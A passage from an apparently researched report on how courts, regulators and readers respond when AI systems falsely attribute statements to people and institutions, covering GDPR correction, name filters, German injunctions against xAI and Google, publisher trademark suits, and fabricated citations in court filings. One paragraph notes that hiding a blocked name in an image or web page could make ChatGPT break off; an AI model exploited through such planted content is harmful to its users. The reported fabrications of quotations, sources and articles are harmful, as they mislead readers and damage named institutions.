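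The most workable reading of the GDPR is that each answer about a person is personal data, whether or not the model stored anything. The duty to correct would then require the developer to make a known falsehood very unlikely in future answers. A regulator could check this by asking the question many times in many forms, and could use the "every reasonable step" standard to decide what rate of error to tolerate. Holmen would still face a small probability of being called a murderer again. Someone who expects correction to work as it does for a hospital file will find that unsatisfying, but the only way to guarantee that the system never repeats the claim is to prevent it from discussing him.

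### Blocking names

OpenAI has blocked ChatGPT from writing some people's names, including Brian Hood's. This drew attention in late November 2024, when users discovered that ChatGPT's replies stopped with an error message when they reached the name "David Mayer". The same happened with several other names, including those of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist, and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and restored it.

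The abrupt stop suggests that a filter outside the model checked the text as it appeared. Such a filter requires few resources and works however the user phrases the question, as long as the answer spells out the name. It does not block an accusation that identifies Hood only by the office he held, as "the mayor of Hepburn Shire".

Blocking a name also affects other people who have it. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not use ChatGPT to sort the register, and a David Mayer looking for work could not use it to draft a CV with his name at the top. The filter also hindered lawful discussion. Turley comments constantly on public affairs, but a student could not get a summary of his published arguments. Scorza's case is more troubling because his authority had temporarily forced ChatGPT offline in Italy in 2023, and citizens have good reason to ask about the people who make such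 decisions. Anyone could also disrupt a stranger's use of ChatGPT by hiding a blocked name in an image or web page, which made ChatGPT break off when it tried to read it.

The harm from blocking a name depends on whose name it is. Blocking "Arve Hjalmar Holmen", the unusual name of a man with no public role, would inconvenience almost nobody. Blocking a common name or a public official's name is a poor remedy for one false statement, and a regulator that routinely accepted it would be restricting many people's access to true information to protect one person.

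### German courts on whose statement it is

Companies and associations cannot use the GDPR, which protects only human beings. In Germany they can rely on a corporate personality right, which protects their standing in public and in business. A claimant seeking only an injunction does not have to prove fault. The defendant also has to show that damaging factual claims are true. These rules remove the obstacle that has troubled most American plaintiffs, so the parties argue instead about whether an AI system's output is the defendant's statement.

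In August 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which Grok said got a high share of its funding from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any federal money. On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg regional court issued a brief order banning xAI, the company behind Grok, from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

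The court held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on Grok's account. It saw no reason to think that users would discount a post because an AI had written it, and found that they would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as fact-based. The order is a weak precedent, though, because xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true and the court gave only a few sentences of reasons on responsibility.

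A Munich court considered the question much more fully on 28 May 2026, in a case that Google contested. Two related publishing companies had found that when someone typed the name of their online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised victims on what to do. Its main source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

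In LG München I (2026), the judges held Google directly responsible for the content of an AI Overview. Google had argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. Under German law, search engines generally have to act only once someone has alerted them to an obvious violation, but the judges refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews. Their main reason was that the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It also had its own wording, structure and advice, and only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it.

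The judges gave two further reasons for treating the overview differently from a list of links. The first was that people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without AI summaries. The second was that Google can compare its own summary with the pages it cites, even though it can't investigate whether every page on the web is true.

Google also argued that users could see the links and knew they had to check AI output. The court answered that a person who makes a false statement is not excused just because readers could have found the truth with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that people read without turning to the article. The judges added that an overview would be of little use if users had to check every link. Durkin reached a similar conclusion in Illinois, though only in deciding that Keene's lawsuit could continue.

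The judgment's strongest argument is that if Google were not liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue over a damaging falsehood. They could not sue the law firm or any other linked site, because none of them had made the accusation. Misattribution creates this gap because the supposed source is innocent and the system that invented the claim is not a legal person.

The court also classed the statement that the business was "known for" dubious practices as an opinion. German law usually protects even harsh opinions, but the court gave this one less protection because it rested on a false link to other companies and because an algorithm had produced it. The judges saw the overview as mainly a commercial service and only secondarily an exercise of free speech. If higher courts agree, a harsh opinion will be harder to defend when an AI company publishes it than when a newspaper columnist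 does.

The two courts' tests could lead to different results. If a Grok post on X accurately repeated a newspaper's false claim, xAI would be responsible under the Hamburg reasoning because it presented the claim on its own account. The Munich judges put most weight on claims that went beyond the sources, which a faithful summary would not contain. Neither test is easy to apply to a private chat in which an assistant quotes a page word for word.

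The court rejected the publishers' objection to one claim, that they worked with a debt collection agency, because the claim is not damaging in itself and they had not shown it to be false. Newer overviews no longer contained the other accusations and even warned users not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company. The court did not consider this enough, because Google had not given a binding promise and its algorithms might display the old text again. The uncertainty that makes correction so difficult under the GDPR therefore counted against Google. Both German decisions are preliminary injunctions, and Google has said it will challenge the Munich ruling.

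### When the source's name is a trademark

Grok's post about Campact ended by citing the television news programme Tagesschau and reports of the German parliament as its sources. The Hamburg judges did not examine whether either had reported the claim, and did not need to, since neither was a party to the case. An organisation in Tagesschau's position has a different complaint, because it has not been accused of wrongdoing but has had its name attached to a false claim. In the United States, news publishers have used the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, for this kind of complaint.

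False designation of origin covers uses of a name that are likely to confuse people about who made or approved a product. The best-known form is passing off, in which a seller presents its own goods as someone else's. Dilution covers harm to a famous name even without confusion. It includes blurring, which weakens the link between a name and its owner, and tarnishment, which damages the name's reputation by associating it with something shoddy. Only names widely recognised by the general public qualify, so *The New York Times* can use this claim but a small local paper usually cannot.

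The most detailed ruling so far came in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. Fourteen publishers, including *The Atlantic*, Forbes and the Guardian, sued Cohere, which makes the Command R+ model that Wallat and colleagues tested. The publishers allege that when a user turns retrieval off and asks for a particular article, Command models often invent the whole text and present it under the publisher's name.

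Judge Colleen McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, called the trademark claim against Cohere "a classic passing-off claim" and let it continue. Like Adams in the Starbuck case, she had to assume that the allegations were true. Her order therefore establishes that invented articles can support a trademark claim, but not that Cohere broke the law.

Cohere argued that it had not used the publishers' names in commerce, since customers buy access to a model and not a particular answer. McMahon replied that the names appeared in a free trial designed to attract paying customers. Cohere also objected that the publishers had not identified any confused readers. McMahon did not require them to, because the names Cohere used were identical to the publishers' own. She found confusion more plausible because the publishers had announced licensing deals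 with other AI companies, so a reader could reasonably assume that Cohere had one too.

Cohere's best argument was that it had only named the source, which trademark law allows so that people can, for example, review a car or report on a newspaper. The publishers answered that, by this logic, anyone could put Chanel's name on a handbag that Chanel had not made. Judge McMahon agreed that the exception does not cover falsely attributing one's own goods to someone else, but left the final decision on this defence for later.

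McMahon also had to address *Dastar*, a 2003 Supreme Court case about a company that had sold someone else's television footage as its own. The Court held that trademark law could not be used this way to enforce credit for creative content. McMahon read the decision as covering only reverse passing off, which means taking credit for another's work. On her reading, it did not cover the publishers' complaint that Cohere had credited its own work to them. If she is right, the Lanham Act covers some misattribution but not most plagiarism.

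An invented article is close to a counterfeit product, but a shorter attribution is less like one. When Gemini wrote "according to CBC News" above a list of causes for the Los Angeles fires, users knew that Gemini had written the answer. CBC would have to persuade a court that users also thought CBC had supplied or approved the material. A dilution claim doesn't require proof of confusion, but the statute exempts news reporting and commentary, and an AI company might argue that its summaries qualify.

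Other publishers have made similar allegations, and none is known to have obtained a final ruling on them:

- The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging among other things that their products often attribute false information to it. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed some of the news organisations' claims that April and kept others.
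- Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the owner of the *New York Post* accuse Perplexity of crediting made-up text to their publications, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025). Perplexity failed to have the case dismissed or moved to California, but that ruling concerned jurisdiction and venue, as Bloomberg Law's *Copyrights & Trademarks/Jurisdiction (S.D.N.Y.)* (2025) explains.
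- The *Times* has brought its own trademark claims against Perplexity. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* describes them, like those of Dow Jones, as untested in this kind of case.
- Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025 and OpenAI six months later. They object to undisclosed omissions as well as inventions, according to Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II*.

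The complaint about omissions is the most ambitious of these. A shortened encyclopaedia entry can mislead readers who take it to be complete, even if every word is true. But every summary omits something, so the publishers will need to show that the presentation implied the entry was complete. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI disputed the allegations and defended its models as "grounded in fair use". That is a defence to copyright claims and does not answer the charge that ChatGPT put Britannica's name on errors.

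The Dow Jones case may produce the most useful evidence. Moreno (2026) reported in *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs* that a judge ordered Perplexity in April 2026 to hand over seven more months of user activity logs. The order came in a copyright dispute, but such logs could also show how often invented text reached real users under a publisher's name, which no outsider has been able to measure.

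### ANI's case in India

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. Most of the argument has concerned copyright, but ANI also alleges that ChatGPT attributes false information to the agency. One example, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), was an interview or podcast appearance by a political figure that never took place.

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are a limitation of the model and have not actually harmed ANI's reputation, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* (2026). The first argument is weak because a known defect does not excuse the damage it causes. The second is stronger because ANI would need evidence that subscribers or readers saw the false reports and thought less of the agency as a result.

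On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction. He held that Indian courts could hear the case and that, on a first look, OpenAI's use of ANI's articles for training was fair dealing, an exception to copyright. CMS lists no finding on false attribution, and the ruling settles nothing about the invented interview. The European Commission's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI’s Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the ruling concerns only temporary relief. ANI has appealed, and in September the court asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

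### A false byline in the United Kingdom

Trademark law protects the *Guardian*'s name but does little for a *Guardian* columnist whose byline appears on an invented article. In Britain, section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as its author. They don't have to be professional writers or show that the work harmed their reputation. The right lasts for 20 years after death, whereas nobody can sue for defaming the dead.

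Alan Clark, a Conservative politician famous for his diaries, relied on the right not to be falsely named as an author in a 1998 case against the *Evening Standard*. The newspaper had run a parody called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary" under his photograph. It named the real author, Peter Bradshaw, but the judge found that the heading and design still led many readers to think Clark had written it. The case suggests that a disclaimer will not always protect a publisher from liability for a prominent false byline.

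Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a real columnist's views on rail fares, and it produces 800 words under her name. The attribution is false, and the text is long enough to count as a literary work if a person had written it. A developer could object that no person wrote it. British copyright law has treated the person who arranges for a computer to generate a work as its author, but lawyers disagree about whether machine-written text can be original enough to qualify. If it cannot, the columnist would lose her claim because the forgery had no human author, which would be strange given that the law is meant to protect her name.

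A bigger difficulty is that the right is infringed mainly when someone issues copies to the public, and one answer in a private chat probably does not meet that test. If the answer counts as a communication to the public instead, the columnist has to show that the developer knew or had reason to believe the byline was false. "Reason to believe" is easier to prove than actual malice, especially if she has already complained about the same article.

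Her claim would be clearer against a user who posted the article online, if the user had reason to doubt it. The law fits invented quotations poorly, because a made-up sentence attributed to a minister in a news summary does not present the minister as the author of a work, and a single sentence may be too short to count as a work. No British court is known to have applied section 84 to a chatbot.

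### Holding a company to its chatbot's words

In all of these cases, a person or organisation objects to statements that someone else's system attributed to them. Air Canada's dispute concerned its own system. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay.

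Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). In February 2024 he found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare.

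The chatbot had linked to a page that stated the real policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another or check the two against each other. The Munich judges later took a similar view of Google's links. But Moffatt's position was stronger than that of most people who read a false claim in an AI answer, because he had asked Air Canada about its own rules, which it was best placed to know.

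The decision does not bind other courts, and it offers little information about modern language models. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and the tribunal had no evidence about how the chatbot worked. But the principle applies regardless of the technology, so a company that invites customers to rely on its website is responsible for taking reasonable care over what appears there.

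That reasoning would not make Air Canada liable if ChatGPT or Gemini had invented the same policy. The airline would not have chosen the system, offered it to customers or been able to check its answers. A misled passenger would instead have to claim against the AI company, and prove both that it owed a duty of care when describing another company's fares and that it was reasonable to rely on a general-purpose assistant. Air Canada would still have to deal with passengers who believed it had made the promise.

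## How false attributions affect an institution's credibility

OpenAI argues in the Delhi case that ChatGPT's hallucinations have not harmed ANI's reputation. Such harm depends on how readers react to a false attribution, and researchers have tested only parts of that reaction.

An institution's credibility is readers' willingness to accept a statement because that institution made it. *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) follows research from the 1950s in describing two components of credibility: expertise, which is readers' belief that the institution knows the facts, and trustworthiness, which is their belief that it reports them honestly. A broadcaster can look careless when an AI system falsely credits it with a wrong death toll, and dishonest when readers suspect it has hidden an article.

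Credibility is different from popularity. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues asked readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German daily, to rate their trust in various outlets from 0 to 3. Readers gave their own paper an average of 2.9 and the tabloid *Bild*, which sells far more copies, about 0.8.

Credibility is also different from reliability, which is how often the institution is right. A false attribution can lower an outlet's credibility even though its reporting is as accurate as before. This also harms readers, who start to doubt accurate reports.

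### From a false claim to lost trust

When the BBC asked Copilot whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. This answer would damage the BBC's credibility only if a reader saw the claim with the BBC's name attached, believed that the BBC was reporting it, learned that no such trial was under way, blamed the BBC, and trusted its later reports less.

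Some evidence suggests that readers notice the names of the outlets an AI cites. Researchers at Northwestern University found that people scanned an AI answer's citations for outlets such as CNN, often without opening the links. Participants described trust as a "transitive property" that passed from CNN to the AI, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* also took linked sources as an assurance of accuracy. But these findings rely on people's accounts of their own habits. As Vaccari and colleagues note, people who reach news through search engines and social media don't always remember which outlet it came from. Readers who forget that an error was attributed to the BBC can't blame the BBC for it.

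A trusted name also makes a false claim more believable. In 2023 Vaccari and colleagues showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock-up message about climate change or voter identification. The message was true or false, and either carried a BBC News logo and link or named no source. One false version claimed that the Earth would cool by 2°C this century. Participants rated the message from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true). False messages averaged 1.65 without a source and 1.89 with the BBC's name, about the same as true messages without a source, which averaged 1.84.

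The effect was small. The BBC's name explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, and even when a false message carried that name, the average participant was unsure whether it was true. A message with a BBC logo also looks more like the BBC's own work than a paragraph by Copilot does.

A survey about AI answers supports the same conclusion. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK, conducted for a publishers' trade body. Trust in an answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. This is only a correlation, and it could partly reflect that some people are more trusting than others. The trade body also has an interest in showing that AI companies need its members.

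Many readers will never learn that the claim is false. In the Ipsos survey, 37% did not realise that AI tools can make up information or sources. A trusted name may also discourage questions. Vaccari's participants were less inclined to ask the sender for more information when a message carried the BBC's name, though about as likely to say they would check it online. Corrections also have limited reach. In 2018 a fictional video of a nuclear war, made to look like a BBC broadcast, spread so widely on WhatsApp that the BBC had to issue a clarification. The video circulated again four years later.

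A reader who opens Copilot's link will see the article's date and realise that Copilot made the mistake. The greatest risk to the BBC's credibility therefore comes from readers who find out elsewhere that there is no trial but never open the link.

Because all five steps have to happen, each answer probably reduces trust in the BBC only slightly. If half of the remaining readers got past each step, about 3% of the people shown the claim would trust the BBC less. That could still be a lot of people for an outlet that assistants cite every day.

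### What people told the BBC

The main evidence on whether people blame news outlets for AI errors is a survey of 2,000 people across the UK, which the BBC published in October 2025 alongside the EBU study. According to the EBU, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI news summary contained errors. Just over a third said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35.

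Ponsford (2025) reports in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* that 36% of adults in the survey said AI providers should ensure the quality of AI answers, and 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules. Another 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when AI summarisation caused the error. Yet 35% "instinctively agree" that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. According to ASIS International, people in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible.

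The difference between 23% and 35% may come from the wording. The first three figures add up to 90%, which suggests people had to choose one main answer, whereas the 35% seems to come from a statement they could accept or reject. People tend to agree with statements in surveys. "Responsible" is also ambiguous, since someone can think the BBC should police the use of its name without thinking it made the mistake.

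The 42% figure has a similar weakness. An error in a summary can come from the AI or the article it summarises, and a person who suspects the article has good reason to trust its publisher less. The figure would be more worrying if the question had made clear that the article was correct.

A survey question about a hypothetical error states that there is an error and an original source, so it can't show how many people would have noticed either. It also can't show how much trust they would lose, for how long, or whether they would read the BBC less. People often predict their own behaviour poorly, and this question encourages answers that make them sound discerning.

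### Experiments on errors and trust

In three experiments with 2,951 people, Dawson, Bista and Wilson (*Is trust a zero-sum game?*, 2025) tested how trust changed after a mainstream, counter-mainstream or neutral outlet made a serious error about food regulations or COVID-19 precautions. Trust in the outlet fell in each case, and trust in its competitors did not rise. In several cases, people lost trust in all the sources, including those that had made no error.

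This supports the last step of the argument, that readers who blame an outlet will trust it less. But the outlets in these experiments had made the errors themselves. A reader who knows that an AI system garbled an accurate report has much less reason to lose trust in the outlet.

In February and March 2025, Campante and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment on AI and news trust. They gave a short quiz to 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, nearly all of them subscribers. Half tried to tell AI-generated photographs from real ones and on average got 28% right. The others had the easier task of naming the countries where photographs had been taken.

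The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). It lowered trust in the newspaper by about 0.02 points on the three-point scale, or roughly 0.06 standard deviations. Yet those readers visited the newspaper's website about 2.5% more often over the next three days. After five months, they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to have kept their subscriptions, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

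Campante and colleagues' explanation is that if everything online becomes harder to trust, a careful newspaper loses a little credibility but its rivals lose more, so readers depend on it more. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports a compatible result from two experiments, in which news stories about misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more.

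Misattribution could still be worse for a newspaper than a general flood of fakes. The benefit that Campante and colleagues found depends on readers being able to recognise the newspaper's work, and a false attribution puts the newspaper's name on something it did not write. Readers might respond by going directly to its website, which would help it, or by no longer trusting what carries its name. The experiment can't show which is more likely because no participant saw a false statement credited to the newspaper. The participants were also loyal readers, and the increase in visits came from those who already read the most.

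Other experiments on AI and trust in news have tested labels instead of errors. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed disclosure, but both disclosures made participants more likely to check an article's sources. If a short warning on an AI answer had the same effect, it could protect the BBC as well as the reader, because more people would open the link and see whose mistake it was. The study was small, though, so this needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

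No known published experiment has shown people a false AI attribution, revealed the error and then measured their trust in the named institution. Such a study could randomly assign readers an accurate or a false AI summary of a BBC article. Of those who saw the false summary, half would learn only that a claim in it was wrong, and half would also learn that the AI had introduced the mistake. A week later, everyone would rate how much they trust an unrelated BBC report. Comparing the groups would show how much trust the BBC loses and how much of it returns when readers know the AI was at fault.

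### A joke presented as reporting

Gemini's answer to Radio France about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute shows how a broadcaster might lose credibility without anyone discovering an error. Gemini repeated a lewd joke about Musk's right arm from "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment. It named the segment as its source but described it only as a Radio France broadcast.

A reader who takes Gemini's answer for Radio France's news reporting may immediately think less of the broadcaster, because serious broadcasters don't cover the subject that way. Radio France's evaluator complained that Gemini conveyed false information under the broadcaster's name. Regular listeners would probably recognise the programme and blame Gemini. The link wouldn't help someone unfamiliar with the programme, because it led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper.

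Radio France's concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction by its own staff, who were assessing an answer they had generated for a test. Nobody measured how ordinary readers would respond to that answer.

### Articles that seem to have disappeared

Checking the source can make matters worse when the link to NRK is invented. A reader who opens the old BBC article can see that Copilot misused it, but an invented NRK link leads only to an error page. If the reader then suspects that NRK quietly deleted the article, as the broadcaster feared, NRK's reputation for honesty suffers even if the reader doesn't doubt its accuracy.

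Dead links are common, however, and most people probably blame a technical fault. Readers who already think NRK is biased seem most likely to suspect a cover-up, so the links may deepen distrust more often than they create it. NRK could reduce the risk cheaply with an error page explaining that AI tools sometimes invent addresses. If NRK kept a list of every address it had used, the page could also show whether an article had ever existed there.

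Assistants also wrongly told users that broadcasters had not covered a story. When asked about the World Cup, ChatGPT falsely claimed that ZDF had no information, and Perplexity did the same when asked about Vladimir Putin. ZDF called this damaging to its reputation. The effect on credibility is less obvious, since readers may think ZDF's coverage is thin but still believe what it publishes.

### An alert under the BBC's name

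Apple's AI features for the iPhone included automatic summaries of news notifications. One summary wrongly attributed to the BBC a report that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Apple shelved the news summaries in early 2025, according to Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy*.

Lost trust seems most likely in this case. The reader had not asked an AI assistant anything, and the false claim appeared where the BBC's own alerts normally do. It was also about a famous crime, so anyone who looked for more news would soon have learned that it was untrue. A reader could easily have blamed the BBC without ever thinking of Apple.

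The error became a news story, and the coverage blamed Apple. This gave people who saw the coverage good reason not to blame the BBC, but people who saw only the alert had no such reason. Withdrawing the feature prevented further errors without telling them about this one. No known study measured trust in the BBC among people who received the alert.

### Experts who do not exist

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts in two months, including "Sarah Chen" and "Javier Morales". None of them existed. After the EFF tried to contact the site, News-USA Today published another article quoting an executive director the EFF has never had. In its post, which Techdirt republished, the EFF described the site as "hallucinating or fabricating" staff, which leaves open whether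 a language model or a person invented them.

An invented expert is harder to expose than an invented remark by a known person. "Sarah Chen" does not exist, so she cannot deny a quote as Sharon Graham can, and a reader who can't find her online may assume she is a junior employee. The style of an article that quotes her is also unlikely to alert readers. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and Santos Silva, 2025) had 1,601 people in Spain and the UK rate fake news articles, and found no significant difference in trust between those written by humans and those written by ChatGPT.

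The EFF says that false quotations misstating its positions damage the public's and reputable media's trust in it. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and few people may have read the five articles that contained them. Obscure topics also limit the risk, and one article was about a 3D model of a video-game character. Another was about police use of Flock's licence-plate cameras, a subject on which people expect the EFF to comment. That article could do more harm, because a reporter looking for the EFF's view on surveillance might repeat an invented one, and lawmakers or donors might then hold the group to it.

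### Doubting genuine statements

If people learn that AI systems often invent quotations, they may also doubt statements that an institution really did make. A health agency's warning would then be easier to dismiss, even for people who had never seen a false statement attributed to the agency.

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Viewers were then more likely to classify online news as false, but no better at telling true news from false. The small fall in trust among readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fits this pattern. In both studies, however, the researchers taught participants about AI fakes in general rather than exposing them to misattributions. The size of the effect in ordinary life is unknown, and a little more suspicion is not always bad for people who currently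 believe too much.

An institution could also exploit doubts about whether quotations are real by disowning a genuine statement. A council that regretted calling strikers greedy might claim that an AI system had made up the quotation. Scholars call the benefit of such a denial the "liar's dividend". Political scientists have tested it using scandals involving American politicians. They found that a politician could win back some support by dismissing a true written report as misinformation, but that the tactic did not work against video. No comparable test is known for institutions that blame an AI system for their own words.

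If an institution disowned a real statement by claiming that an AI system had invented it, the claim would often be easy to disprove, because institutions publish press releases, film their meetings and leave copies of their web pages in public archives. It would be harder to disprove for a remark that a spokesperson made by phone to a reporter who kept only written notes. Readers would then have to choose between the reporter's word and the institution's, and every well-known case of an invented quotation would make the denial a little more believable.

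## Invented quotations in court filings, news reports and official documents

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing rulings that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan warned that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by claiming to doubt its authenticity. The case also shows how a private error enters the public record. An assistant invents a statement, a professional adopts it, an institution publishes it, and other people cite it. Anyone can stop the error at any of these steps by comparing the statement with its supposed source.

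### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it invented several, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", an opinion supposedly written by Adalberto Jordan, a real federal appeals judge.

Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of "Varghese" but could not find it, though it is unclear whether he did so before the first filing. He assumed the case was unpublished or hard to obtain. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read the brief for style but did not read any of the cases it cited.

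Avianca's lawyers looked up the cited decisions and reported two weeks later that they could not find most of them. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. When Judge Castel ordered copies of the decisions, LoDuca and Schwartz filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them, "Varghese", "gibberish". It named three judges, one of whom sits on a different court, and attributed quotations to real decisions that do not contain them.

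Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases after Avianca challenged them. The harms he listed included damage to the reputations of judges and courts falsely named as authors. He ordered the lawyers to send each of those judges a letter enclosing his ruling, according to the court's summary in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Southern District of New York, 2023).

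### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has built a database of court decisions involving material that AI systems made up. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In all but a few of these cases, a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. In the rest, AI use was only alleged.

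In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin separates fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. His entry for Mata's case lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. One decision can involve all three, so the total number of decisions is not a count of invented quotations. Fabricated citations were the most common type up to mid-December 2025, and false quotations were also frequent, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026).

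Checking whether a cited case exists can expose an invented case, but not a false quotation from a real one. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) examined a motion that quoted *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* as saying, "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." *Deutsch* is a real case, but it concerns an arrest warrant and does not contain the sentence. The judge could not find those words in any case, in Delaware or elsewhere.

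The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and he does not consider the total very high. The decline is encouraging, but it may partly reflect a shift towards errors that are harder to spot. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian points out that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and a court reported it.

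People without lawyers account for most of the American cases. In October 2026, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for them and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These figures can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

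In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on an invented ruling credited to a senior judge. In another, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim personal statement that would make a judge "weep when reading". These statements are supposed to tell the court, in a person's own words, how a crime has affected them. Even if the mother agreed with every sentence, the judge would have been reading emotion that the officer had requested from Copilot. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence.

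### When the correction keeps the error

On 18 May 2026 an American judge fined a lawyer $1,000 over seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings he cited or misrepresented them. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk had caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. The clerk's check did not cover Claude's changes. If an AI system changes a draft after it has been checked, the draft needs to be checked again.

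Lawyers in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a corrected brief the day after their opponents pointed out fabricated quotations in the original. In her order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that they had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. That decision concerned the use of company money for personal benefit and contained no such principle.

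Removing the quotation marks from an invented quotation in a brief leaves a claim about what the judge meant, which can be just as false. The error also becomes harder to find, because readers can no longer check it by searching the decision for the quoted words.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Richard Rollo, the Delaware lawyer who signed the brief, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the Perplexity product he used. He left citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

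According to Brinsa, the Justice Department's misconduct office found that a federal prosecutor filed fabricated quotations and then blamed a draft submitted by mistake, without disclosing that an AI system had produced the quotations. The excuse was believable because lawyers sometimes file the wrong draft, but it gave the court a false account of where they came from.

### Judges who withdrew their own rulings

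The opposing side and the judge normally have a chance to catch a false quotation in a lawyer's filing, but an error in a judge's decision becomes part of an official ruling as soon as the court issues it. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew decisions after lawyers found errors in them.

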